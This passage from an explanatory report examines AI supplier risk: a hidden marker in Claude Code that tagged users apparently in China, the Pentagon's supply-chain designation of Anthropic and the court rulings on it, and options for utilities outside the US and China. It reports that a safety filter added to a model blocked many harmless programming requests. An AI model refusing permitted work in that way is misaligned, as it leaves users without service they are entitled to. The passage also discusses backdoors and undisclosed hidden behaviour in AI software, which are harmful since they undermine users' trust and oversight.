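Bork reports in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* that Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the marker was a test, begun in March, to counter abuse and distillation, and that the company had since removed it. Anthropic also said that the Chinese users the database was advising should not have been using Claude Code, Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. That doesn't answer the complaint about hidden code. The lists also included Alibaba's cloud, so requests that a German company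 routed through a server there would have carried the marker too.

Both sides had reasons to present the matter in their own favour. In June Anthropic had accused people linked to Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities. Alibaba then banned its employees from using Anthropic's products, effective 10 July.

The marker counts as demonstrated access by the standard applied to Chinese suppliers. Two developers found it in Anthropic's software and the company confirmed it, which is much stronger evidence than anyone has published for hidden radios in Chinese inverters. But the access was narrow. Mainland China has one official time zone, so the "location" showed little more than that the user was probably in China.

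The claim about identity has less support. The security company Penligent, in its analysis *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, found nothing in the published code that would identify an individual device. It also found no evidence that the marker stole files or let anyone control a computer remotely. The code that Thereallo published does add the user's email address, unhidden, to the same block of text, and the database's claim may refer to this address.

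The marker fits the opening section's broad definition of a backdoor because it was a hidden behaviour with a trigger its maker chose. It did not give anyone a way into the computer, so Global Times' *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, overstates the case. But it reasonably asks why Anthropic did not tell users. Thereallo, who did not consider the feature malicious, made the same criticism. No public record shows that Anthropic used the marker to harm a customer.

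Testing the model would not have revealed the marker, because it was in the ordinary software around the model. The Chinese database advised organisations to monitor their network traffic more closely, but this would have helped little, because the marker was sent to no new destination and added at most a few bytes to a request. About three months after the marker first appeared, Thereallo discovered it, and only by reading the program.

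*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's critical infrastructure. He was concerned that such models make it easier to find flaws and attack systems, but he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. His warning is about what hackers could do with the models, so it is not evidence of supplier access.

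### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The American government has also called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not agree "in good conscience".

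In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out where necessary. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The health department said it would disable Claude, which it had given to all its staff two months earlier under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year.

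*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) lists two legal bases for the designation: a defence purchasing law and part of the supply-chain legislation that DHS later used against DeepSeek. Anthropic went to court in March. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

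The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The technical part of this argument is hard to dispute, because the company trains the model, decides what it should refuse, and can change a hosted model for all its customers at once. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method but also stopped a larger number of harmless requests during routine programming. The government had wanted that change, but a commander could reasonably worry about an unwanted one during an operation. No public record appears to show that Anthropic has ever altered a model to obstruct the military.

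The same argument applies to any company that hosts its own models, including OpenAI and Google, so the ability to change a model does not by itself explain why the government singled out a supplier that had just refused its terms. Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the measure retaliation and said it would discourage companies from speaking frankly to the government about how it uses their products. The breadth of Hegseth's statement supports her view. The Pentagon could have protected its own systems by no longer buying Claude for them, without stopping contractors from using it for work such as writing advertisements.

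The two rulings concern different laws, and their reasoning can be compatible because a government can identify a real risk and still act on it to punish a critic.

The case shows a problem with judging suppliers mainly by nationality. The government said it worried that Anthropic could change its models, and the dispute showed that the company might disagree with its customer. Both can be true of any supplier, but a foreign supplier's government can also give it orders. A French utility has to consider what Anthropic and Washington might do if it uses Claude, or what Alibaba and Beijing might do if it uses Alibaba's hosted models. Nationality helps to identify who could put pressure on a supplier, but a buyer that checked nothing else would approve a domestic company that could turn the service off.

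### What other countries can do, and at what cost

Woodward and Rogoyski say the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the leading models. They advise organisations elsewhere to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback.

Two American suppliers would protect a utility if one of them went bankrupt or quarrelled with a customer, but a single order from Washington could cover both. Adding a Chinese supplier reduces that danger but brings back the concerns about DeepSeek. The utility also has to test its work on each model and may send sensitive data to two companies instead of one. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge the expense, but say price changes and competition have already pushed many organisations into similar arrangements.

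Running open-weight models locally gives more control. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Grogan argues that open weights suit governments well because a vendor cannot withdraw a model that the government already holds. A local copy does prevent withdrawal, but it could still contain a planted backdoor.

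Large models also need a lot of equipment. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it released in July 2026. The fallback may also be less capable. British and American government testers ran K3 through a simulated attack on a company's network, and it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. A utility would notice that difference if it used AI to probe its own defences, but probably not if it used AI to summarise maintenance records.

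Governments can also restrict open-weight models. In July, Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that utilities store the model's file locally, keep enough computers to run it, and regularly practise switching to it from the hosted service.

Most countries cannot build a leading AI model themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that each leading model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, whereas Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a budget that covered a leading model's final training run this year would cover only about 8 percent of the cost two years later, though growth may be slowing.

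The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and has accepted limits on cooperation with China. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a particular industry costs much less, at under $10 million per model.

Governments can also negotiate for guaranteed access, including advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Such promises may not remove the incentive to build alternatives. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems, even though many European countries were American allies.

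Most utilities have cheaper ways to reduce their dependence. Scheduling pumps does not require one of the world's most capable models, and a utility can return to simple automatic rules if its model stops working. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection today by spending on the basic security of critical infrastructure than by spending the same amount on training models.
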